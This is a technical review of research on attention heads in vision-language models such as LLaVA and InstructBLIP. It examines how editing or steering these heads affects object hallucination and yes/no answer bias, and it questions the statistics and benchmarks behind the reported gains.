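In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) use heads as an alarm and leave their outputs alone. They chose 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5 whose attention to the image drops around invented objects and whose removal affects the probability of those words. If the heads give less than 8 percent of their attention to the image, a controller lowers the logits of all object words by

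penalty = 10 × (0.08 − share of attention on the image)

The penalty is at most 0.8, enough to roughly halve a word's odds, so it changes only close decisions. On 400 photographs, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 37 to 31 percent. The share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 15.6 to 14.1 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

Sandhu and colleagues got a much larger effect by also training small changes to the weights of these heads. Only 23 percent of captions then contained an invented object, but the average caption shrank from 61 to 30 words and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78 to 70 percent. The training examples favoured short captions written by people, so part of the improvement comes from the captions being shorter. The same training on randomly chosen heads from the same layers brought no improvement, so the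 choice of heads mattered, but this doesn't show that the model bases its words more closely on the image.

In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) study cases where a separate passage of text contradicts the image and the user has said which to trust. They patched heads from runs with only the image or only the text and used just 10 examples to choose 30 heads that influence which source the model follows. Biasing these heads' attention towards the image raised the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers that followed the image from 47 to 80 percent. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers raised it to 55 percent.

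Deleting the text works even better, at 85 percent. But when the text agrees with the image, having both gives 94.5 percent, and deletion would lose this benefit. Pan and colleagues therefore also tested a version that steers more strongly the more the model's image-only and text-only predictions differ. It kept most of the benefit of agreeing text while handling conflicts. A false premise can't be deleted, because it is part of the question.

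### The price of a condition

MACI needs pairs of misleading and ordinary questions with known answers, both to score the heads and to train the detector. Sun and colleagues generated their labels automatically, by adding noise to images or disturbing the visual tokens, but their classifiers may then recognise artificial damage better than naturally occurring neglect of the image. Causal Route Gating needs no labels, but each token takes 2.3 times as long. The adaptive method of Pan and colleagues needs 200 labelled examples to set its threshold and two extra predictions per question.

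MACI's detector also makes mistakes. It ranks a random misleading question above a random ordinary one in 89 to 95 percent of cases for objects, but in only 77 to 89 percent for attributes. Missed conflicts reduce the benefit, especially on unfamiliar data. On MMMC's object questions, MACI achieved 86 percent of the average reduction from permanently switching off the driving heads. On another dataset of contradictory questions, for which Jiang and colleagues didn't retrain the detector, it achieved only 63 percent. The heads were the same, so the detector must account for the shortfall.

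False alarms matter more when false premises are rare. Suppose 5 percent of questions are misleading, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it flags 45 misleading and 95 ordinary ones, so about two thirds of the edits are unnecessary. A threshold chosen on an equal mix of misleading and ordinary questions would be too low in this setting.

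MACI's own results give a rough break-even point. If it prevents G points of hallucination on misleading questions and costs C points on ordinary ones, it does more good than harm when the share of misleading questions exceeds

C / (G + C)

This gives one prevented hallucination the same weight as one lost correct answer. With the first judge's figures, the threshold is about 9 percent for LLaVA-NeXT and 26 percent for LLaVA-7B. With the second judge's figures, it is about 14 percent for LLaVA-NeXT and 6 percent for LLaVA-7B. For Qwen3-VL, it is 2 percent with the first judge, but the benefit is only four points.

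A much simpler alternative is to ask the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this instruction alone lowered LLaVA-NeXT's hallucination rate on object questions from about 62 to 41 percent, a reduction similar to MACI's. But it barely helped LLaVA-1.5 and made a small Qwen2-VL model worse. The two studies used different judges and started from different rates, and Jiang and colleagues didn't compare MACI with such an instruction. Until someone tests both on the same questions, it's unclear whether MACI's labels and detector are worth the extra work for a model that follows instructions well.

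## How much accuracy changes, and what the change consists of

In Wang and colleagues' tests, rescaling both lists of heads raised average accuracy on the GQA questions by 4.8 points in LLaVA and 4.6 points in InstructBLIP. Accuracy rose on all seven tasks in both models. The table shows accuracy in percent, including the effect of removing only the ten negative heads.

| Task | LLaVA, no edit | Negative heads removed | Both lists rescaled | InstructBLIP, no edit | Negative heads removed | Both lists rescaled |
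|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 76.13 | 79.73 | 80.27 | 77.53 | 80.47 | 81.27 |
| Material | 78.84 | 83.77 | 85.31 | 81.38 | 85.08 | 86.84 |
| Animals | 96.45 | 97.01 | 97.10 | 96.17 | 97.38 | 97.48 |
| Vehicles | 90.29 | 92.70 | 92.87 | 90.06 | 93.10 | 93.85 |
| Indoor items | 83.80 | 88.58 | 89.77 | 87.14 | 92.78 | 92.83 |
| Actions | 88.21 | 92.89 | 93.29 | 90.88 | 95.19 | 96.03 |
| Spatial relations | 77.85 | 85.33 | 88.92 | 87.64 | 95.59 | 96.77 |

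When the gains are recalculated as numbers of questions, LLaVA answers 691 more of the 12,647 questions correctly and InstructBLIP answers 658 more. This removes 35 percent of LLaVA's mistakes and 42 percent of InstructBLIP's. Spatial relations account for 216 of LLaVA's 691 additional correct answers, and animals for only seven. LLaVA gained 11 points on spatial relations but only 4 on colours, where it started at a similar level, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain the large spatial gain.

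Removing the negative heads alone produces about four fifths of the accuracy gain on average. The share ranges from 68 percent, for LLaVA on spatial relations and InstructBLIP on materials, to 99 percent, for InstructBLIP on indoor items.

A gain after removal doesn't prove that the removed heads were harmful. In *Process then Retrieve*, question answering also improved slightly after the vision heads that had contributed most were removed. The random removal in V-SEAM roughly shows how much accuracy changes when heads are chosen arbitrarily. In InstructBLIP, removing ten random heads raised accuracy on actions by 1.0 point and lowered it on spatial relations by 1.1 points. In LLaVA, no task changed by more than 0.7 points. Most of the gains in the table are well above these changes, but the gains for animals are not clearly larger.

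### Averages that leave out a task

The main accuracy table of Wang and colleagues gives one figure per concept level. LLaVA's score for objects, 93.37 percent, averages only animals and vehicles. With indoor items included, the score is 90.18 percent before the edit and 93.25 percent after it. Leaving them out makes the model look more accurate but the edit less effective, since the gain drops from 3.1 points to 1.6. For InstructBLIP, including indoor items raises the gain on objects from 2.6 points to 3.6. Objects still improve less than attributes and relations in both models.

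The reported averages for relations don't match the averages of their subtypes either, whether or not those are weighted by the number of questions. For LLaVA, the reported average is 83.29 percent before the edit and 90.66 percent after it, but the mean of the two subtypes is 83.03 and 91.11 percent. For InstructBLIP, the mismatch reaches 1.2 points. These discrepancies are small compared with the gains. With all seven tasks included, the average of the three levels rises from 83.57 to 89.05 percent in LLaVA and from 86.61 to 91.73 percent in InstructBLIP.

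### The same questions choose the heads and test them

V-SEAM uses the correct answers to the GQA questions to rank the heads and set their scaling factors, then measures accuracy on the same questions. Some of the chosen heads will suit quirks of these questions, and that part of the gain would disappear on new ones.

Wang and colleagues partly address this by using random samples of the questions to choose the heads. They repeated each test ten times and averaged the results. The share of the gain in the table is recalculated from their averages.

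| Questions used to choose heads | LLaVA accuracy | Share of full gain | InstructBLIP accuracy | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no edit) | 83.57% | – | 86.61% | – |
| 10% | 86.30% | 50% | 88.23% | 32% |
| 20% | 88.44% | 89% | 89.75% | 61% |
| 30% | 88.82% | 96% | 90.90% | 84% |
| 50% | 88.94% | 98% | 91.48% | 95% |
| All | 89.05% | 100% | 91.73% | 100% |

With 10 percent, LLaVA keeps only half the gain and InstructBLIP a third, so their description of the result as comparable to the full one is too generous. The description fits LLaVA at 20 percent and roughly fits InstructBLIP at 30 percent.

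These are still not tests on new questions, because the full test set includes the sample used to choose the heads. But that overlap can explain only part of the gain. LLaVA gets 16.4 percent of the questions wrong without an edit, so correcting every mistake in a 20 percent sample would raise overall accuracy by 0.2 × 16.4, or 3.3 points. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, so at least 1.6 of them must come from questions outside the sample. The same calculation for InstructBLIP gives at least 0.5 points. The true figures are probably much higher, because a fixed set of factors is very unlikely to correct every mistake in the sample. Testing only on the other 80 percent would have measured the gain on new questions directly.

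A 10 percent sample has 107 animal questions, and LLaVA gets about four of them wrong, so V-SEAM has only about four mistakes to use in picking ten negative heads. Accuracy on animal questions still rose to 97.01 percent, almost as high as with all the data. Four mistakes are hardly enough to identify heads specific to animals. The gain more likely comes from heads with a broad effect, such as the three late heads on all of LLaVA's negative lists, which would rank high in almost any sample.

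### Why the significance tests overstate certainty

Wang and colleagues also report that the gains are statistically significant. For each concept level, they drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions, called folds, and calculated LLaVA's gain in each. They then ran a t-test on the 1,000 gains, as if these were independent measurements:

t = mean gain / (standard deviation / √number of folds)

For attributes, the mean gain across 1,000 folds was 7.92 points, with a standard deviation of 2.96, which gives a t of about 85. But the folds reuse the same 2,800 questions, so drawing 4,000 folds would double t without adding any new questions.

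The spread between folds can give a fairer estimate. The standard deviation of 2.96 points is for samples of 100 questions, so the standard error for all 2,800 would be about 2.96 × √(100/2,800), or 0.56 points. The attribute gain of 5.3 points is still more than nine times that, so chance in the selection of questions can't explain the gains on the larger tasks. It could matter for animals, where LLaVA's net gain is seven questions. If the edit corrected ten answers and made three correct ones wrong, for example, a difference at least that large would arise by chance 9 percent of the time.

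Even a correct standard error does not account for the bias from choosing the heads on the test questions, because every fold uses the same heads.

The mean gain across the folds, 7.92 points, is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Resampling should roughly reproduce the gain on the full set, but accuracy there rose by only 4.1 points on colour questions and 6.5 on material questions, so no mixture of the two could produce a gain of 7.92. Either the folds differ from the full set in some other way, or one of the tables contains a mistake.

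### POPE: more objects found, more objects invented

A better test uses questions that weren't used to choose the heads. Wang and colleagues applied the heads and factors from GQA to POPE and raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points, but they don't specify which of the seven pairs of lists they used. In LLaVA, the GQA heads even did slightly better than heads chosen with 20 percent of the POPE questions, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

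They report accuracy and recall, which is the share of objects present that the model finds. Because half of the right answers are yes, these two figures also determine the false-alarm rate F, the share of absent objects that the model reports as present. With A for accuracy and H for recall,

A = (H + 1 − F) / 2, so F = 1 + H − 2A

For LLaVA on the popular part, where the absent objects are common, F rose from 1 + 0.767 − 2 × 0.858 = 0.051 before the edit to 1 + 0.798 − 2 × 0.866 = 0.066 after it. The last two columns of the table contain recalculated values.

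| Model and part of POPE | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, popular | 85.8 → 86.6% | 76.7 → 79.8% | 5.1 → 6.6% | 2.36 → 2.34 |
| LLaVA, adversarial | 83.5 → 84.3% | 76.7 → 79.5% | 9.7 → 10.9% | 2.03 → 2.06 |
| LLaVA, random | 86.7 → 88.5% | 76.7 → 80.0% | 3.3 → 3.0% | 2.57 → 2.72 |
| InstructBLIP, popular | 84.2 → 85.7% | 73.1 → 79.5% | 4.7 → 8.1% | 2.29 → 2.22 |
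| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 83.0 → 84.8% | 73.1 → 78.3% | 7.1 → 8.7% | 2.08 → 2.14 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 85.2 → 86.9% | 73.1 → 79.0% | 2.7 → 5.2% | 2.54 → 2.43 |

In five of the six rows, the edited model finds more of the objects that are present but also reports more that are absent. On the popular part, InstructBLIP answers "yes" correctly about 96 more times out of 1,500 and wrongly about 51 more times. Part of the accuracy gain therefore comes from answering "yes" more often, which helps because both models lean towards "no" on these questions. Unedited LLaVA, for example, misses 23 percent of the objects present on the popular part but reports only 5 percent of the absent ones.

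The figures for the random part are less certain, because it has only 2,910 questions and may not be exactly balanced. The reported F1 scores also imply somewhat different false-alarm rates for the edited models on the popular part, 6.0 percent for LLaVA and 9.6 percent for InstructBLIP. Both rates are still higher than before the edit.

The last column separates how well a model tells present from absent objects from how readily it says "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas from signal-detection theory:

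d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes the two cases better, and a lower c means it answers "yes" more readily. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses the same measures for VLMs that judge whether two photographs show the same animal, because a model that always answered "yes" would score 50 percent even if it ignored the photographs.

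Measured by d′, the models distinguish present from absent objects about as well as before. Three of the six d′ values rise and three fall, and the average change is close to zero. On the popular part, c falls from 0.45 to 0.34 for LLaVA and from 0.53 to 0.29 for InstructBLIP.

The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally for present and absent objects. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that this assumption failed for all three text models tested. If it fails here in the same way, a shift towards "yes" lowers d′ slightly even if the model tells present from absent objects as well as before. The small drops on the popular part then needn't mean that the model got worse at this, and the small rises on the adversarial part would underestimate the improvement. A real improvement on POPE is therefore most likely on the adversarial questions, which ask about absent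 objects that often appear together with those in the picture.

### One constant does as well

Research on another way of reducing hallucination suggests how far a mere shift can go. Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time with a damaged input, such as a noisy image, and moves the logits away from those of the damaged run. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, compared three versions of it with a rule that ignores the image. They took the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", added the same constant b to every question, and let the model answer "yes" if

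logit(yes) − logit(no) + b > 0

With b = 0.84, an answer changes from "no" to "yes" if "no" leads by 0.5, but not if it leads by 2. This constant raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 85.49 to 86.86 percent, more than any of the three contrastive methods did. The gain of 1.4 points is also slightly larger than V-SEAM's average gain of 1.1 points for the same model, recalculated over the three parts.

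The comparison isn't entirely fair to V-SEAM, because Bendre and colleagues chose the best constant on the POPE questions used for the comparison, while V-SEAM's heads were chosen on GQA. But fitting a single number to 9,000 questions allows little overfitting, so the constant's advantage is probably small.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, used a similar rule, which changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. Their LLaVA-1.5-7B started at almost the same accuracy as Wang and colleagues' did.

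| Part of POPE | Near-ties changed to "yes" | V-SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1 → 89.6% | 86.7 → 88.5% |
| Popular | 85.8 → 87.3% | 85.8 → 86.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.6 → 83.6% | 83.5 → 84.3% |

The rule beats V-SEAM on the random and popular parts but brings no gain on the adversarial part, which is some evidence that V-SEAM does more than shift answers there. However, the rule raised the share of "yes" answers on that part by 7.5 points, while V-SEAM raised it by only about 2, so a rule that changed fewer answers might have helped. Given LLaVA's original d′ of 2.03, signal-detection theory predicts 84.5 percent accuracy at the best possible threshold, just above V-SEAM's 84.3. The other five results are also below their corresponding limits, so a shift alone could in principle have produced all six gains.

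### A point or two on POPE is a small difference

Differences in set-up can change POPE scores by more than V-SEAM does. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, found that a program can read LLaVA's answer from the wrong tokens. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "yes" depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it. One scoring method compares two lower-case tokens that LLaVA never chose in 9,000 questions. On the adversarial part of POPE, this method lowered F1 from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's output was the same.

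V-SEAM's results for LLaVA don't seem to have this fault, because the unedited model's F1 on that part is 82.3. The InstructBLIP results are more puzzling, because V-SEAM's edited model scores lower than the unedited model did when Jayakumar and Thilak tested it with the answers read correctly. The edited model's F1 is 84.1 on the popular part and 85.4 on the random part, compared with 85.5 and 88.2 for their unedited model. The two groups used different prompts, which may explain the gap. If so, a better prompt could raise F1 more than editing the heads does.

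The prompt could also determine whether a shift towards "yes" helps. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 57.9 percent of the adversarial questions, while the recalculated figure for the unedited model in V-SEAM is 43.2 percent. Saying "yes" more often would probably have lowered accuracy in Chan and colleagues' set-up.

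POPE's labels also contain mistakes, because the annotators of the underlying image collection didn't mark every object. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels and drops ambiguous questions, which moved some models from near the top of the ranking to the bottom. *SpecLook* (2026) reports on a system that can answer after a single view of the picture. Of 234 single-view answers that counted as wrong on POPE, 137 were right according to the corrected labels, and another 41 were to questions that *RePOPE* had dropped.

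V-SEAM's gain for LLaVA on the popular part is 24 questions out of 3,000, so corrected labels could change it noticeably. The gain could even grow, since some of the new false alarms may be real objects that the annotators missed. Rescoring the saved answers with the corrected labels would show whether it grows or shrinks.

### Open questions improve too

COCO-QA provides the best evidence that the edit does more than shift answers towards "yes", because its questions are open-ended. Wang and colleagues again used heads found on GQA.

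| Type of question | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80.48 → 82.35% | 65.54 → 68.49% |
| Object | 85.15 → 86.40% | 78.40 → 80.12% |
| Location | 61.84 → 62.98% | 67.39 → 69.01% |

All six scores rise, by 1.1 to 3.0 points. With at least 15,000 questions of each type, these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. They are much smaller than the 5-point gain on GQA, as expected if part of that gain came from fitting the test questions or the yes/no format.

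On open-ended questions, however, an edit could also raise accuracy by changing which words the model prefers. COCO-QA takes its questions and answers from image captions, so the expected answer is often the most ordinary word for something. An edit that made the model prefer plain colour words would raise its score on the colour questions even if it recognised colours no more accurately. Basile and colleagues showed that changing a few heads can greatly alter how often a model mentions colours. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen heads for COCO-QA, and they left out its counting questions. Comparing the kinds of words in the answers before and after the edit would help rule out this explanation.

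### What pushes a model towards "yes"

If some of V-SEAM's heads control the balance between "yes" and "no", research on this bias should help identify them. The closest work, by Chan and colleagues, concerns groups of layers rather than single heads. They examined LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention to the tokens before the image, which contain a start marker and a general instruction. These tokens carry little information about the question but often receive most of the attention.

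In the last eight layers, the researchers set this attention to zero and redistributed it to the image and the question in proportion to the attention each already received. They used question sets in which small changes to the image or text reverse the right answer.

| Question set | Right answers that are yes | "Yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42% | 89.8 → 59.6% | 45.6 → 53.3% |
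| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7 → 66.7% | 60.2 → 66.0% |
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4 → 75.4% | 53.4 → 57.9% |
| MME | 50% | 42.3 → 29.0% | 79.0 → 72.8% |

The edit lowered the share of "yes" answers in every set, but accuracy fell on MME, where the model already leaned towards "no". Redistributing the attention only to the question generally worked better than redistributing it only to the image, so the bias didn't come only from too little attention to the image. Removing the attention without redistributing it had little effect.

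LLaVA's three general negative heads, L29.H11, L30.H11 and L31.H11, are in these same eight layers. They may affect the balance between yes and no rather than any particular concept, which would explain why they appear on all seven lists. Nobody seems to have tested this. A researcher could mask the three heads and measure how the gap between the yes and no logits changes, separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. If the gap moves in the same direction by about the same amount in both groups, the heads mainly shift the threshold.

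The direction of the bias also depends on the kind of question. *H-POPE* (2024) reports that models tend to answer "yes" when asked whether an object exists, but usually "no" when asked about its attributes. V-SEAM chooses separate heads for each task, so it could correct a bias towards "yes" in one task and towards "no" in another. The gains on GQA could then consist partly of seven separate threshold adjustments.

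Even LLaVA's large gain on spatial relations could in theory come from a shifted threshold alone. By the signal-detection formulas, such a shift could raise accuracy from 77.85 to 88.92 percent if the unedited model was right on about 99 percent of the questions where one answer was correct and 57 percent of those where the other was. The unedited model would then say "yes" to roughly 71 or 29 percent of the questions, depending on which answer it favored. That bias is strong, but much weaker than on Winoground, which tests whether a caption's word order fits the picture and where LLaVA says "yes" 95 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues don't report recall for GQA, so the calculation used for POPE can't be repeated here.

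### Tests that would separate perception from shifted answers

A fair comparison would use a fitted threshold as the baseline and new questions for the test:

1. Divide the GQA questions into two parts that share no pictures.
2. Use one part to choose the heads and factors for each task, and to find the best constant b for the unedited model and for the edited one.
3. On the other part, compare the unedited model, the constant alone, V-SEAM alone, and V-SEAM with its own constant.
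4. Report recall and false alarms as well as accuracy.

If V-SEAM with its own constant clearly beats the constant alone, the difference can't come from the threshold. The new questions show how much of the gain came from choosing heads on the test set. A held-out split without the constant wouldn't rule out a threshold shift, because such a shift can also carry over to new questions.

Bendre and colleagues used a more direct test that would also work for head editing. They measured how much contrastive decoding changed the gap between the two logits on each question, then replaced each change with the average. For the version that adds noise to the image, this raised accuracy from 85.04 to 86.48 percent, so letting the change vary by question had reduced accuracy. If the same replacement lowered V-SEAM's accuracy, this would show that the edit responds usefully to the individual image and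 question.

Paired pictures offer another check. *NaturalBench* (2024) asks the same question about two pictures with opposite answers. One of its measures adjusts the threshold so that the model has to answer "yes" for one picture and "no" for the other. The result then depends only on which picture gets the higher score for "yes", so adding a constant to both scores can't change it. V-SEAM already has suitable pairs, because each edited image, such as the metal chair, reverses the answer to the original question. The check would have to include the pairs on which the unedited model fails, which the patching experiments discard.

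Testing on unrelated tasks would show how much the edit harms the model's other abilities. Yin and colleagues found that the noise version of contrastive decoding raised LLaVA's accuracy on the random part of POPE by 1.5 points but lowered its perception score on MME from 1,475 to 1,390 and worsened its image descriptions. Wang and colleagues tested V-SEAM on POPE and COCO-QA, which both ask short questions about everyday photographs. Harder tests would include describing images, counting, reading text in images, and applying the spatial heads to colour questions.

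The easiest check is for answer bias, which needs no new model runs if the answers from the GQA experiments still exist. *HallusionBench* (2023) recommends two measures: the difference between the share of "yes" answers and the share of questions whose correct answer is yes, and the share of mistakes that are wrong "yes" answers. Calculating both for each of the seven tasks, before and after the edit, would show which tasks shifted toward "yes" or "no".

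## Whether the heads and the gains carry over to other models

V-SEAM's gains were measured on two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Anyone working with a newer model needs to know whether the same heads do the same job, whether the same search finds useful heads, and whether the same edit raises accuracy. A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others.

### The same head in another model

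Wang and colleagues list positive and negative heads for the same seven tasks in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Matching the lists for each task, positive with positive and negative with negative, gives 14 pairs. Within these pairs, the two models share only two heads, L7.H20 on the positive lists for indoor items and L9.H28 on the positive lists for spatial relations. Random lists would share about 1.4 heads in total across the 14 pairs, so chance could explain the two matches.

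When the tasks are pooled, eight heads appear on both LLaVA's and InstructBLIP's lists, but three of them have opposite roles. L10.H1, for example, is negative for colour, indoor items and actions in LLaVA but positive for spatial relations in InstructBLIP. Copying LLaVA's factors into InstructBLIP would therefore rescale an almost arbitrary set of heads.

The language models' origins explain much of this. Both are called Vicuna-7B, but LLaVA-1.5 uses version 1.5, which is based on Llama 2. InstructBLIP came out two months before Llama 2, so its Vicuna is based on the original LLaMA. The two language models therefore come from separate training runs. Because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, L16.H1 in one has no particular connection with L16.H1 in the other.

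Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, compared heads across nine models of the LLaVA type, with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. The models asked for a comparison of four families of language model: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 3 and Phi-3. The researchers used counting questions with one-digit answers and recorded each head's attention at the point where the model produced the digit. They combined the head's total attention to the image with a concentration score:

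concentration = 1 − H / log N

Here H is the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how widely they spread, and N is the number of tokens. A head that attends equally to all tokens scores 0, and a head that attends to only one scores 1. The heads' scores correlated at more than 0.8 between models in the same family, but at less than 0.1 between models from different families.

A family here means models built on the same language model, whatever their product names. The 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and ViP-LLaVA both start from Vicuna 1.5, while LLaVA-1.6 has a Vicuna version and a Mistral version. The high correlation within families suggests that different kinds of visual training leave the heads' roles largely the same. V-SEAM's lists of key heads for LLaVA-1.5 might therefore be useful in the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6, although similar attention doesn't guarantee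 a similar effect on answers.

The low correlation between families is weaker evidence, because it compares heads with the same number. Suppose two models each have one head in layer 10 that finds the object, but it is head 3 in one model and head 17 in the other. The correlation would be close to zero even though both models work the same way. To find out whether the models differ, a researcher would have to match heads by what they do.

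### Similar patterns under different numbers

LLaVA and InstructBLIP are more alike in the patterns in their lists of heads than in the head numbers. The table counts list entries by layer, so it counts a head once for each list it appears on.

| Layers | LLaVA, positive | LLaVA, negative | InstructBLIP, positive | InstructBLIP, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| 5–12 | 29 | 32 | 55 | 46 |
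| 13–16 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 17–28 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 29–31 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 10 |

In both models, about 60 of the 70 positive entries are in layers 0 to 16. InstructBLIP's are mostly in layers 5 to 12, while many of LLaVA's are in layers 13 to 16. In the patching results, the most influential attention layer also came earlier in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA. This may be because InstructBLIP's Q-Former has already selected image information to suit the question, which leaves less of this work for the language model.

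The lists also show whether tasks at the same concept level share heads in both models. The next table gives the average number of heads that two lists have in common.

| Lists compared | LLaVA, same level | LLaVA, different levels | InstructBLIP, same level | InstructBLIP, different levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.4 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Negative | 5.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Negative, without heads on all seven lists | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

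Positive heads are mostly specific to a concept level in both models, so this finding carries over. The claim that negative heads generalise broadly holds better in InstructBLIP than in LLaVA. In LLaVA it depends on three late heads, but InstructBLIP's seven negative lists still overlap considerably without L30.H30, the only head that appears on all of them.

A fault in the code could have produced another apparent similarity between the models, the presence of a late, general negative head in both. LLaVA's three such heads have index 11 and InstructBLIP's has index 30, and each of these numbers appears suspiciously often on that model's list.

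Some architectures differ too much for a direct comparison of heads. BLIP has separate cross-attention heads, through which the text attends only to the image. LLaVA has only self-attention heads, which process image and text tokens in one sequence. Golovanevsky and colleagues found that BLIP's cross-attention heads ground the answer in the image, but they didn't find this role for LLaVA's self-attention heads. The LLaVA result doesn't extend to all models without cross-attention, since Kadir and Sonntag found self-attention heads in Qwen3-VL whose attention to the image affects the answer. InstructBLIP has cross-attention, but only in the Q-Former, which V-SEAM doesn't search.

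### Running the same search again

A search method can work on a new model even if it finds different heads there. Repeating a word-list search takes only the words and the new model's unembedding matrix. Basile and colleagues repeated their image classification experiments with LLaVA-NeXT-13B, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and report that the results confirm the trends in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. This supports the search as a way of finding heads that affect whether a model produces the right class name, but it doesn't show that strengthening those heads would improve the answers.

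Bi and colleagues tested their visual heads by masking them in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6-7B. Masking the top 20 heads from the first third of the layers lowered POPE accuracy by 28 to 30 points, which left both models close to guessing. Masking random heads from the same layers lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. So the search finds important heads in both models, but the two models belong to the same family. It's unclear which model depends more on these heads, because one table lists accuracies for unedited LLaVA-1.6 that another lists under LLaVA-1.5.

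Gandikota and Bau repeated their comic-strip steering test, where chance accuracy is 16.7 percent, on a wider range of models. The table shows the best result for each model and the number of heads that produced it.

| Model | Heads steered | Gaze heads | Random other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
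| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The search works well in seven of the ten models, but the number of heads has to be tuned for each model. Steering 100 heads, the best number for Qwen3-VL-8B, gave only 46.7 percent in the 2-billion-parameter model and 32.5 percent in the 32-billion-parameter one. The best number of heads for each model was chosen on the test strips, so the results in the table are slightly inflated.

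The random heads are a poor baseline in some models. In Qwen2-VL, steering them produced nonsense in almost every case, which explains their score of zero. The 66-point gap therefore shows that the model can still answer when the gaze heads are steered, but it exaggerates how much better those heads are at directing the model.

### Why the LLaVA models respond less

Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that gaze heads may form only if the image encoder is trained together with the language model. They count LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Bunny as models with frozen encoders. Bunny and Ovis use the same type of encoder, but only the one in Ovis is trained further. The two models also have different language models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training the encoder.

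Sources also disagree about whether LLaVA-NeXT's encoder was trained. Bi and colleagues list the model, under its other name LLaVA-1.6, as one whose parts were all trained. If they are right, training the encoder isn't enough to produce strong gaze heads, because LLaVA-NeXT's gaze heads beat random heads by only about nine points.

Image preparation can also hide useful heads. LLaVA-1.5 normally crops a wide strip to its centre, which leaves about one panel out of six. With 100 heads steered in the 13-billion-parameter version, squeezing the whole strip into a square instead raised accuracy from 17.8 to 24.7 percent. Each panel then covered four columns of image tokens, but this coarse grid can't fully explain the weak result, since InternVL3.5 reached 62.7 percent with only two or three columns per panel.

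LLaVA-1.5's gaze heads have some effect, since 39 percent is well above both guessing and the result for random heads. V-SEAM's masking also finds influential heads in the 7-billion-parameter version. A model can therefore have heads that matter for visual questions without a group that is easy to steer.

### Masking tests on five more models

Kadir and Sonntag repeated their search for heads in five more models and tested them on eight benchmarks, including counting, mathematical and spatial questions. The table gives the necessity scores from their masking test. Each range covers five lists of heads found from the tokens of the question or the answer.

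| Model | Question or answer tokens | Random heads | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.140–0.211 | 0.006–0.032 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.217–0.231 | 0.025–0.043 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.366–0.402 | 0.070–0.097 | 0.022 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 0.204–0.254 | 0.005–0.023 | 0.024 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.071–0.133 | 0.004–0.033 | 0.024 |

All 25 lists in the second column beat their random sets. Kadir and Sonntag drew only one random set per list, but this matters less for masking than for steering, where random sets differ far more. Heads found from the last token again had little effect, except in Qwen3.5-9B.

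Qwen3.5-9B may be an exception because it has few heads to choose from. Only a quarter of its layers use standard attention, and the others have no standard attention weights to score. If 100 heads are most of the total, every search will return nearly the same list, which would explain why all six lists scored between 0.217 and 0.231. The same problem seems to appear in another experiment, where 100 random heads shared 76 to 78 heads with the chosen lists in one of eight models. Two random sets of 100 share 100²/N heads on average, where N is the total, so that model probably has only about 130 heads. A fixed list size of 100 is not a sensible choice for such a model.

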